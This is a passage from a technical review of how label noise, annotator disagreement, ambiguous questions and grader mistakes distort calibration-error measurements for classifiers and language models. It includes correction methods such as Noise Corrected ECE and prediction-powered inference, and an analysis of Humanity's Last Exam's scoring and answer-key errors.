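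This result depends on the simulation labelling an item 1 when its true probability of "yes" is at least one half and 0 otherwise, which amounts to a majority vote. If each label were instead drawn at random with the true probability, the exact model's ECE would tend to zero as the sample grew, as Leznik concedes. Leznik also argues that ECE would still favour overconfident models, because a prediction of 0.51 is about 0.5 away from either label. But ECE averages the labels in a bin before taking the difference, so these distances mostly cancel.

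The main reason to use Soft Mean ECE with annotator shares is therefore precision. For 100 items in the 60% example, the standard error of a bin's average is about 5 points with one person's label per item and about 2 points with the share among five people. A score of exactly zero requires the true probabilities, which a panel of annotators only estimates. Averaging within bins also hides errors on individual items, as it does in ordinary ECE.

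### Recalibrating to votes or to people

The choice of label also affects recalibration. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of items, one with a true 70–30 split. Temperature scaling fitted to majority votes reduced ECE against the votes from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised ECE against randomly drawn human labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

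The harm was milder on real annotations. The table shows ECE against randomly drawn human labels for ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels per CIFAR-10 test image.

| Temperature scaling fitted to | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original confidences) | 27.8% | 5.0% |
| Majority votes | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| All human labels | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| One random human label per item | 2.8% | 1.5% |

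Fitting to majority votes still helped both models, but much less than fitting to human labels. One label per item was enough because recalibration only needs the right average at each level of confidence. Tao and colleagues found the same in six other comparisons, four of which used simulated dermatologists. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports a similar result for training. Individually drawn labels and full distributions both gave a smooth ECE of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority votes.

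Fitting temperature scaling to a better target doesn't help a model identify which items are ambiguous. For RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, fitting to all human labels instead of majority votes cut ECE by more than two-thirds, but the Brier score, which Tao and colleagues computed against the share of annotators who chose each label, fell only from 0.537 to 0.520.

The choice of target can also change which model looks better calibrated. Kohli trained one classifier on majority votes and another on the full human distributions. Each had the lower ECE when measured against the kind of label it was trained on (0.036 versus 0.098 for majority votes, and 0.031 versus 0.090 for the human distributions). A published comparison of calibration on a subjective task is hard to interpret unless readers know which labels it used.

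### Ambiguous questions

In question answering, disagreement often comes from the question. "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" has a different answer for each game. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer to a given reading. If $d$ stands for a reading of question $q$, the probability of answer $a$ combines the two:

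$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q).$$

A model that knows every Fallout game's setting may still be unsure which game the user means. Ambiguous questions are common. The earlier study that introduced the AmbigQA dataset found that more than half of the Google searches in NQ-Open were underspecified.

Cole and colleagues prompted PaLM, a Google language model, to state its interpretation of a question and then answer it. They compared three measures of confidence: the probability of the generated text, the share of ten samples that matched the model's main answer (repetition), and one minus the ratio of distinct answers to samples (diversity). Under loose scoring, an answer was correct if it matched the answer to any interpretation listed in the data. Under strict scoring, it had to match the answer to the listed interpretation closest to the one the model had stated. Neither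 method tested whether the model had understood what the asker meant, because the data don't record that.

| AmbigQA | ECE, loose | ECE, strict | AUROC, loose | AUROC, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability | 0.316 | 0.287 | 0.731 | 0.724 |
| Diversity | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Repetition | 0.120 | 0.147 | 0.821 | 0.812 |

Strict scoring lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 41.9%. ECE fell by the same 2.9 points for text probability and diversity, which suggests that these confidences were mostly too low. It rose by 2.7 points for repetition, which was mostly too high. Diversity and repetition look about equally well calibrated under loose scoring, but diversity looks clearly better under strict scoring. AUROC hardly changed. The experiment used only one model and graded by exact match, which probably rejected some correct answers under both scoring rules.

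A question can also be clear but have several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. If 6 of 20 samples say acetaminophen, 12 say ibuprofen and 2 are wrong, then 90% of the samples are correct, but confidence measured by agreement among the samples is only 0.3 for acetaminophen.

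Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average agreement-based confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Wang and colleagues don't report ECE, but it must be at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is about 0.26 for the questions with six answers. The model's stated confidence fell only from 94.8% to 92.3% and remained far too high.

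When a question has several correct answers, confidence should match the probability that the given answer is one of them, not the share of people who give it. Ibuprofen, for example, doesn't become a worse answer when more people think of acetaminophen. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, but this raised AUROC on the mixed questions only slightly, from 75.3 to 76.7, and it gives every answer to a question the same confidence, including the wrong ones.

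### Are the shares only carelessness?

One objection to matching confidence to the share of annotators who chose each answer is that these shares mix real ambiguity with mistakes. If 10% of annotators answer yes/no items at random, the yes share drops from 100% to 95% on an item where every careful annotator says yes, but only from 60% to 59% on an item where 60% of them do. Random answers therefore distort the clearest items most, and a model fitted to the shares would express doubt about items that aren't ambiguous.

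In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much annotator disagreement is error. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

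By this definition, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had at least one wrong label, so the objection is partly right even for trained annotators. But removing the errors only reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. When the other annotators decided which labels were valid, the average was 1.28. The amount of ambiguity is uncertain, because annotators may have changed their minds after reading other people's reasons, and a majority of peers may reject a legitimate minority reading. These items also came from a dataset selected for disagreement.

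*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses the same data and attributes most of the disagreement to stable differences between annotators, such as how strictly they judge, rather than to random noise. This is good evidence that carelessness isn't the main cause, but weaker evidence that every label is legitimate, because an annotator who misunderstands the instructions will also make consistent mistakes.

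The share of disagreements caused by annotator error probably varies by task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI responses, which attributed fewer than 25% of the disagreements to pure error. The share is probably higher for factual questions, because they depend less on taste.

Filtering out careless annotators is difficult because the standard models for inferring annotators' error rates assume each item has one true label, so they also remove real ambiguity. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), however, uses annotators' backgrounds to preserve disagreements between groups.

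Even careful annotators may not represent the people who will use a model. Baan and colleagues warn that one set of votes can come from several subgroups, and that the overall vote shares may describe none of them. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive. Suppose 60% of a panel of annotators belong to a group that finds a remark harmless, and the rest to a group that finds it offensive. A model that calls the remark harmless with confidence 0.6 matches the panel. If only 20% of the model's users belong to the first group, that confidence is 40 percentage points too high, and collecting more labels from the same panel would not reveal the error.

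## Can the measured calibration error be corrected for grader mistakes?

The measured calibration error can be corrected if we know the grader's error rates and they are the same at every confidence level. We can then solve the noise formula for the true accuracy in each bin. If the error rates change with confidence, the correction can be as misleading as the raw labels, so it is safer to have people label a sample of answers from every bin.

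### Correcting the accuracy

Suppose a grader with sensitivity $b$ and lenient rate $a$ accepts a share $\hat p$ of the answers. Solving the noise formula for true accuracy gives

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\hat p - a}{b - a} = \frac{\hat p - a}{J}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges, estimating $a$ and $b$ from answers that people have also labelled.

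The formula also works within a single bin. At confidence 0.9, the strict grader from the earlier examples ($a$ = 0.05, $b$ = 0.80) accepts 72.5% of a calibrated model's answers. The corrected accuracy is (0.725 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.90, which matches the model's true accuracy.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. With 100 answers in the bin, the standard error of the observed accuracy is about 0.045, and dividing by $J$ raises it to 0.060. With perfect labels, it would be 0.030.

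Those figures treat the error rates as known. If people have labelled $m_1$ correct answers and $m_0$ wrong ones to estimate them, the variance of the corrected accuracy $\hat\theta$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_1}\right].$$

With 100 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, the standard error in the example rises to 0.077. Automatically grading more answers shrinks only the first term, so even an unlimited test set would leave a standard error of 0.048.

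Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula, with small adjustments for limited samples. They simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. Their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval around the uncorrected accuracy almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

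They also show how to divide the human labels. When most answers are correct, the estimate of sensitivity matters most, so most of the labels should go to correct answers. A calibration study must also cover low-confidence bins, where the lenient rate matters more.

### Noise Corrected ECE

Hanada and Futami apply the same correction to individual labels. If $A$ is the 0 or 1 from an annotator, the corrected label is

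$$U = \frac{A - a}{b - a}.$$

For the strict grader, an accepted answer gets a label of 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.07. These labels average exactly 1 over correct answers and 0 over wrong ones, though they aren't probabilities. With several annotators, the method takes a weighted average of their corrected labels, and the best weights are larger for annotators whose corrected labels are less noisy.

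Noise Corrected ECE is then ordinary ECE with the average corrected label $\overline U_m$ in place of observed accuracy:

$$\text{Noise Corrected ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \overline U_m - \text{conf}_m\rvert .$$

For estimated error rates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ from a separate sample, Hanada and Futami bound the distance between this estimate and the true calibration error. With one annotator, the distance is at most

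$$L h + \frac{1}{\hat J}\sqrt{\frac{2\,(M\ln 2 + \ln(2/\eta))}{n}} + \frac{\max(\lvert\hat a - a\rvert,\lvert\hat b - b\rvert)}{\hat J}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. The terms cover binning, sampling and mistakes in the estimated error rates, in that order. Here $h$ is the width of the widest bin, and $L$ limits how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence can change.

The sampling term is very cautious. For the strict grader with 1,000 answers, 10 bins and $\eta$ = 0.05, it allows an error of 19 percentage points. The third term is more informative. If a researcher estimates the sensitivity as 0.85 when it is 0.80, this term allows an error of about 6 points, however many answers the grader labels. The bound depends on the true rates, which are unknown, so it can't serve as a confidence interval.

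Noise Corrected ECE also has ordinary ECE's upward bias in small samples, and dividing by $J$ makes the bias larger. In the bin with 100 answers at confidence 0.9, a calibrated model would show an average false gap of about 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 points with perfect labels.

### Estimating error rates without true labels

One grader's labels aren't enough to separate its mistakes from the model's. Two graders can be enough if their errors are independent and researchers can divide the answers into two groups with different accuracy, such as low and high confidence. Here are invented acceptance rates for two graders:

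| | Low-confidence answers | High-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 accepts | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| Grader 2 accepts | 0.420 | 0.740 |
| Both accept | 0.291 | 0.577 |

There are six observed rates and six unknowns: a sensitivity and a lenient rate for each grader, and the true accuracy in each group. The two accuracies are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and the graders' values of $J$ are $J_1$ and $J_2$.

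1. Between the low and high groups, acceptance rises by $J_1(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ = 0.30 for the first grader and $J_2(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ = 0.32 for the second. The product of these rises is 0.096.
2. If the graders' verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.35 × 0.42 = 0.147 of the low group. The excess over this is $J_1J_2\,\mu_0(1-\mu_0)$ = 0.144. In the high group, the excess is $J_1J_2\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)$ = 0.096.
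3. These three numbers determine $\mu_0$ = 0.4, $\mu_1$ = 0.8 and $J_1J_2$ = 0.6.
4. It follows that $J_1$ = 0.30/0.4 = 0.75, and the first grader's lenient rate is 0.35 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.05. The second grader has $J_2$ = 0.80 and a lenient rate of 0.10.

The solution also assumes that the graders do better than chance, since swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data equally well. The solution becomes unstable if the two groups have nearly the same accuracy.

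With three graders, the groups are unnecessary. There are eight possible patterns of verdicts, which give seven independent frequencies, and there are seven unknowns. The standard method is the model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which researchers usually fit by repeating two steps from a starting guess:

1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, given its verdicts.
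2. Use those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the overall accuracy and every grader's sensitivity and lenient rate.

Both methods assume that graders' mistakes are independent given whether the answer is correct. If three graders share an incomplete answer key and always return the same verdict, the Dawid–Skene model will estimate that all three are perfect, and the correction will change nothing. This is a serious problem because language-model judges make correlated errors, so human labels are still the better source of error rates for free-text answers.

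### How well the corrected estimate works

Hanada and Futami first tested their estimator on simulated data with three annotators, whose error rates ranged from 6% to 18%. With 8,000 examples and the annotators' error rates estimated, the estimator was off by about 0.004 on average when the true calibration error was between 0.08 and 0.09. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the estimate averaged 0.013 instead of 0. A majority vote did about as well in one of the miscalibrated cases, because two of these annotators were rarely wrong about the same example.

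The upward bias was clearer in another simulation, with two annotators. After the predictor was recalibrated on true labels, its error relative to the true calibration curve was only 0.006, but Noise Corrected ECE averaged 0.023 on 4,000 test examples. A low estimate is therefore hard to get even for a well-calibrated model.

They then tried recalibration with corrected labels on the four tabular datasets where noisy labels had made temperature scaling harmful. The table gives ECE against the original labels, in percent, averaged over six kinds of classifier.

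| Dataset | Before recalibration | Platt, noisy labels | Platt, corrected labels | Histogram binning, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 12.31 | 2.35 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 10.09 | 2.37 | 1.51 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 14.01 | 1.96 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 11.76 | 3.37 | 2.39 |

Correcting for label noise turned recalibration from harmful to useful on every dataset, though not with every method. Temperature scaling on corrected labels still raised ECE on MEPS, to 12.09%. Noise Corrected ECE was on average within 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of ECE on the original labels. But the simulated annotators made errors at fixed rates and independently of one another, as the method assumes.

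CIFAR-10N is a harder test because its labels come from real people, and nobody knows whether those assumptions hold for them. Histogram binning on the annotators' average responses, described earlier, raised ECE against the original labels from 0.021 to 0.044. Noise Corrected ECE, which didn't use the original labels, rose from 0.024 to 0.047. Histogram binning on corrected labels lowered ECE against the original labels to 0.0047, and Noise Corrected ECE was 0.0048.

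This is the best evidence that the method can work outside simulations. It comes from one easy task, telling animals from vehicles. Different people supplied the labels and probably made fairly independent mistakes. Hanada and Futami didn't test the method on language-model answers.

### Other ways to recalibrate on noisy labels

An earlier method, noisy temperature scaling, handles more than two classes. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* explains, it uses an estimate of the noise to reconstruct what the labels would show without errors. With $k$ classes and a share $\epsilon$ of the labels replaced at random, the corrected accuracy in a bin is

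$$\frac{\hat p - \epsilon/(k-1)}{1-\epsilon-\epsilon/(k-1)}.$$

With five classes and 20% noise, this correction is the same as the one for the strict grader. A second version of the method handles cases where some classes are mislabelled more often than others. Like Noise Corrected ECE, it needs a good estimate of the noise.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, try to do without one. Their method fits isotonic regression but gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the classifier's probability. They tested it on nine small tabular datasets, flipping labels in both the training and the recalibration data, and measured ECE on clean labels.

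| Labels flipped | Random forest, no recalibration | Ordinary isotonic regression | LWCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

The method improved calibration substantially at moderate noise levels, but at 40% noise it did worse than no recalibration. It was also much less effective when one class had more noise than the other, reducing average ECE only from 0.185 to 0.146, compared with 0.191 to 0.080 when both classes had equal noise.

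This approach seems risky when applied to a language model's confidence in its own answers. If the model gives an answer 0.95 confidence and the grader marks it wrong, LWCAL treats the label as suspect. The label will sometimes be wrong, but confident answers marked wrong are also the main evidence that a model is overconfident.

### When error rates depend on confidence

All the corrections based on error rates assume that the rates are the same at every confidence level. Suppose the strict grader's average sensitivity is 0.80, but it accepts 90% of correct answers at high confidence, perhaps because those answers are shorter. If true accuracy in the top bin is 0.9, the grader accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.815 of the answers. Correcting with the average sensitivity gives

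$$\frac{0.815 - 0.05}{0.75} = 1.02.$$

Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a corrected value above 1 is a warning to the researcher, unless the software caps it at 1 without saying so. Sampling noise can also push the corrected value above 1, but in a large bin, a value above 1 suggests that the error rates are wrong.

Often there is no such warning. If true accuracy in that bin is 0.8, the grader accepts 73% of the answers and the corrected accuracy is 0.907, so a model that is overconfident by 10 points at confidence 0.9 looks almost perfectly calibrated. Error rates that vary with confidence are probably common, because word-overlap graders penalise long answers and judges without reference answers do worst on questions they can't answer themselves.

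### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids estimating error rates altogether. Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's acceptance rate and adds the average difference between human and grader labels in a labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - \tilde y_j),$$

where $y_j$ is the human label and $\tilde y_j$ the grader's. Suppose the grader accepts 72.5% of the answers in a bin, and people check 50 others from the same bin. If people accept 45 of the 50 and the grader accepts 36, the difference is 0.18 and the corrected accuracy is 0.905. The estimate is unbiased whatever kinds of mistakes the grader makes, as long as the 50 answers are a random sample from the bin.

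A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only as far as it helps:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the accuracy in the human-labelled sample and $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ is the grader's acceptance rate on the same answers. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely human and grader labels agree. If the grader is useless, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate is close to $\bar y$.

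Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with the error-rate correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the error-rate correction unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has the lowest possible variance for 0 or 1 labels. The table uses their formulas to show how many human labels one bin needs for a standard error of 3 points with the strict grader, if that grader can label unlimited answers.

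| Method | True accuracy 0.5 | True accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 278 | 100 |
| Error-rate correction | 205 | 294 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 133 | 172 |
| PPI++ | 118 | 75 |

In the high-accuracy bin, both the error-rate correction and basic prediction-powered inference are worse than ignoring the grader, and even PPI++ saves only a quarter of the human labels. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the error-rate correction is more precise than human labels alone only if true accuracy is between about 0.17 and 0.83. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was good enough to help at any true accuracy, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

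Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena data, with human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair of models. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the basic version and 0.76 to 0.96 with the error-rate correction. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 0.25 wide by the textbook formula. The judges' $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46, which seems too low for their labels to add anything useful with so few human labels.

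The error-rate correction has one advantage for calibration, which is that a single labelled sample can correct every bin if error rates are constant. Prediction-powered inference can't reuse its average difference across bins, because the difference depends on accuracy. For the strict grader and a calibrated model, the difference is 0.175 at confidence 0.9 and 0 at confidence 0.2. Simulations by Lee and colleagues show the same problem. When the labelled sample and the test set have different accuracies, prediction-powered inference becomes biased, but the error-rate correction doesn't.

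A more informative grader reduces the number of human labels needed. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined the votes of many judges into one probability and found that keeping weak judges usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate ones. Such a probability could replace the grader's 0 or 1 in a version of prediction-powered inference. But the experiments tested choices between two responses, and the method used half of each benchmark's true labels to learn how to combine the votes.

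### Low $J$ and borrowed error rates

Reusing one labelled sample for several models would save money but can reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

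Correcting the estimate with one set of error rates for both models made a wrong conclusion worse. Gemma was about 13 points behind with the uncorrected labels and 33 points behind after the correction (95% interval: 19 to 49). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points (interval: 6 to 24).

The resulting error is large because the correction divides any mistake in the assumed rates by $J$. A 3-point mistake in the lenient rate shifts the corrected accuracy by at most 4 points when $J$ is 0.75, but can shift it by 30 points when $J$ is 0.1.

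Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference in $J$ between models, with confidence intervals. A low $J$ or a clear difference is a reason to distrust the result, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't make it safe to use the same error rates for both models. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet using shared error rates put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were almost tied. A researcher comparing calibration faces this risk in two ways, since error rates can differ between confidence levels as well as between models.

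Chen and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Fiedler study accuracy or win rates, and none of them applies prediction-powered inference or the error-rate correction to calibration error. Hanada and Futami's tests fill part of this gap for the error-rate correction, but only for two-class predictors.

### Auditing the grader within each bin

The formulas above lead to a practical design that doesn't assume constant error rates. It treats every bin as a separate accuracy problem:

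1. Fix the bins before looking at any human labels, using few enough that each can have a reasonable number of them.
2. In each bin, draw one random sample from the answers that the grader accepted and another from those it rejected.
3. Have people label both samples without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's confidence. They should check the facts and not only the answer key, because the key may be wrong.
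4. Calculate the share of accepted answers that are really correct, $\mu_A$, and the share of rejected answers that are really correct, $\mu_R$.

If the grader accepts a share $w$ of the $n$ answers in the bin, the corrected accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = w\,\mu_A + (1-w)\,\mu_R.$$

With $m_A$ and $m_R$ human labels in the two samples, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{w^2\mu_A(1-\mu_A)}{m_A} + \frac{(1-w)^2\mu_R(1-\mu_R)}{m_R} + \frac{(\mu_A-\mu_R)^2\,w(1-w)}{n}.$$

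The first two terms cover the human-labelled samples and the third covers the graded answers. For large, ordinary random samples from the bin, this estimate is equivalent to PPI++ with the best weight. Sampling answers separately for each of the grader's two verdicts also lets researchers collect more human labels where the grader is least reliable.

Suppose a bin holds 400 answers at confidence 0.9, and the grader accepts 290 of them. People check 40 accepted answers and find 39 correct, then check 60 rejected answers and also find 39 correct. The corrected accuracy is 0.725 × 0.975 + 0.275 × 0.65 = 0.886, with a standard error of 0.026. The 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with perfect calibration, even though the gap measured with the grader's labels was 17.5 points. Labelling 100 random answers and ignoring the grader would have given a standard error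 of about 0.032.

The same labels provide error rates for the bin. Sensitivity is 0.725 × 0.975 / 0.886, or about 0.80. The lenient rate is 0.16, but this estimate is very uncertain because only one of the 40 accepted answers was wrong. The corrected accuracy doesn't require a precise estimate of the lenient rate. If all 40 answers had been correct, the formula would have given $\mu_A$ zero variance. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one before calculating the variance avoids this, much as Lee and colleagues do for error rates.

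The overall error is the average absolute gap between corrected accuracy and mean confidence across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Chance inflates this average, as it does for ordinary ECE. If the gaps are squared instead, subtracting each bin's estimated variance removes most of the inflation. In the example, the squared gap is 0.0002 and the variance is 0.0007, so the bin shows no sign of miscalibration.

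Intervals for the accuracy in each bin also give a cautious interval for the total. With ten bins, 99.5% intervals all hold together at least about 95% of the time. Averaging the smallest gaps they allow, using the same weights, gives the lower limit for the total, and averaging the largest gaps gives the upper limit. In the example, the 99.5% interval runs from 0.81 to 0.96, which allows a gap of 0 to 9 points. If every bin were like this one, an audit with 1,000 human labels could show only that the binned calibration error was below about 0.09.

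Fewer bins would narrow the interval for the same number of labels, but they would hide more errors that cancel within a bin. Researchers can also reuse the human labels to compare other confidence methods, which would sort the same answers into different bins. They need to weight each labelled answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, because the audit deliberately checks some kinds of answer more often than others.

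## How far can published calibration figures be trusted?

Published figures can show that a model is badly overconfident, because wrong labels at the rates auditors have found cannot produce a gap of 40 or 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The figures are much weaker evidence that one model is slightly better calibrated than another, or that a model is almost perfectly calibrated. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, is the best test case because several groups have audited its answer key and one has rescored models after correcting it.

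### How HLE measures calibration

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini then extracted both and judged whether the answer matched the key. The UK AI Security Institute reproduces the judge's instructions in the documentation of its own scorer for the exam. Under these instructions, the judge must check only whether the two answers match, and must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This probably makes the verdicts more consistent, but a wrong key then leads directly to a wrong label.

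If a response states no confidence, HLE's judge records 100. A response that breaks off before its final answer is therefore scored as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. Suppose 5% of a model's responses break off this way and the model is otherwise perfectly calibrated. Its ECE would be 0.05, but its RMS calibration error, which HLE reports, would be √0.05, or about 0.22, if those responses filled bins of their own.

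The page for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard credits the calibration code to Hendrycks and colleagues. The method sorts answers by confidence into bins of about 100, as in the version they described for image classifiers, so 2,500 answers make 25 bins. Splitting tied confidences across bins adds some noise, but with bins this size a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of at most about 5 points. Most published HLE errors are between 40 and 90 points.

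### Does every bin enter the sum?

Some published HLE figures are too low to have come from the formula for RMS calibration error. The formula takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across all bins, weighted by bin size. The average of the squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, so RMS calibration error must be at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy.

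Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, published all three numbers for four models. They also calculated the error after replacing each model's confidences with random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100. The formula predicts that second error too. For a model with accuracy $q$, it should be about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + (0.5 - q)^2}\,.$$

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Lowest possible error | Published error | Random confidence, predicted | Random confidence, published |
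|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 35 | 34 | 41 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 59 | 57 | 43 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4 | 96 | 83 | 80 | 47 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85 | 83 | 51 | 45 |

Rounding could explain the one-point shortfall for o3's own confidences, but not the other shortfalls. The most likely explanation is that the code leaves out the last bin, which holds the most confident answers. If that bin also includes any leftover answers, it contains between 100 and 199. Leaving it out would put the random-confidence errors at 35–38 for o3, 37–40 for o4-mini, 39–43 for o3-mini and 44–48 for o1, and each model's published figure falls within its range. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but proving it would require checking the code.

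For HLE the fault would be minor, since it makes very overconfident models look two or three points better calibrated than they are. It would matter much more on a small test set. With 300 answers there are only three bins, so the calculation would ignore the most confident third of the answers.

Scoring software can also miscalculate calibration error when a model answers each question several times. The UK AI Security Institute changed its scorer in December 2025 to fix this. The sample output in its change log shows an error of 0.950 before the change and 0.700 after. The sample illustrates the new format, so it may not show the size of the effect in real runs, but comparisons between figures from before and after the change need checking.

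### Errors in the answer key

HLE's contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple choice. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. The filter makes the benchmark hard, but it also selects for questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the others correctly. The filter lets through 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

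Human reviewers then had to catch those errors. Phan and colleagues used reviewers with graduate degrees but didn't expect them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published literature contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as human review combined with AI analysis. The benchmark's organisers later ran their own audits. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects was 25% when they relied on a single reviewer.

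These rates measure how often experts disagree with the answer key, and sometimes the expert is wrong. But even the lowest, 15.4%, is large enough to limit what HLE can measure. If that share of the keys is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly with complete confidence will score about 85% and appear to have a calibration error of about 15 points.

The same answer key distorts the measured calibration of today's models more than that of the first models tested, which were weaker. A wrong key usually distorts the results by causing a correct answer to be marked wrong, and weaker models give fewer correct answers. If models are as likely to know the answer to a question with a wrong key as to any other, measured accuracy is less than 1 point too low when true accuracy is 5%, and nearly 8 points too low when it is 50%.

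### Rescoring models with a corrected key

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several strong models also attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and found that 668 items needed no change. For items that seemed repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, models proposed others, and the in-house experts chose a final version. They revised 1,143 items and marked 689 as uncertain.

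The researchers then tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision, with HLE's own calibration code.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain | Error before | Error after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 7.9 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 10.0 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 8.8 | 55 | 46 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 7.8 | 56 | 49 | 7 |
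| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 11.5 | 56 | 46 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 8.2 | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 9.1 | 73 | 63 | 10 |

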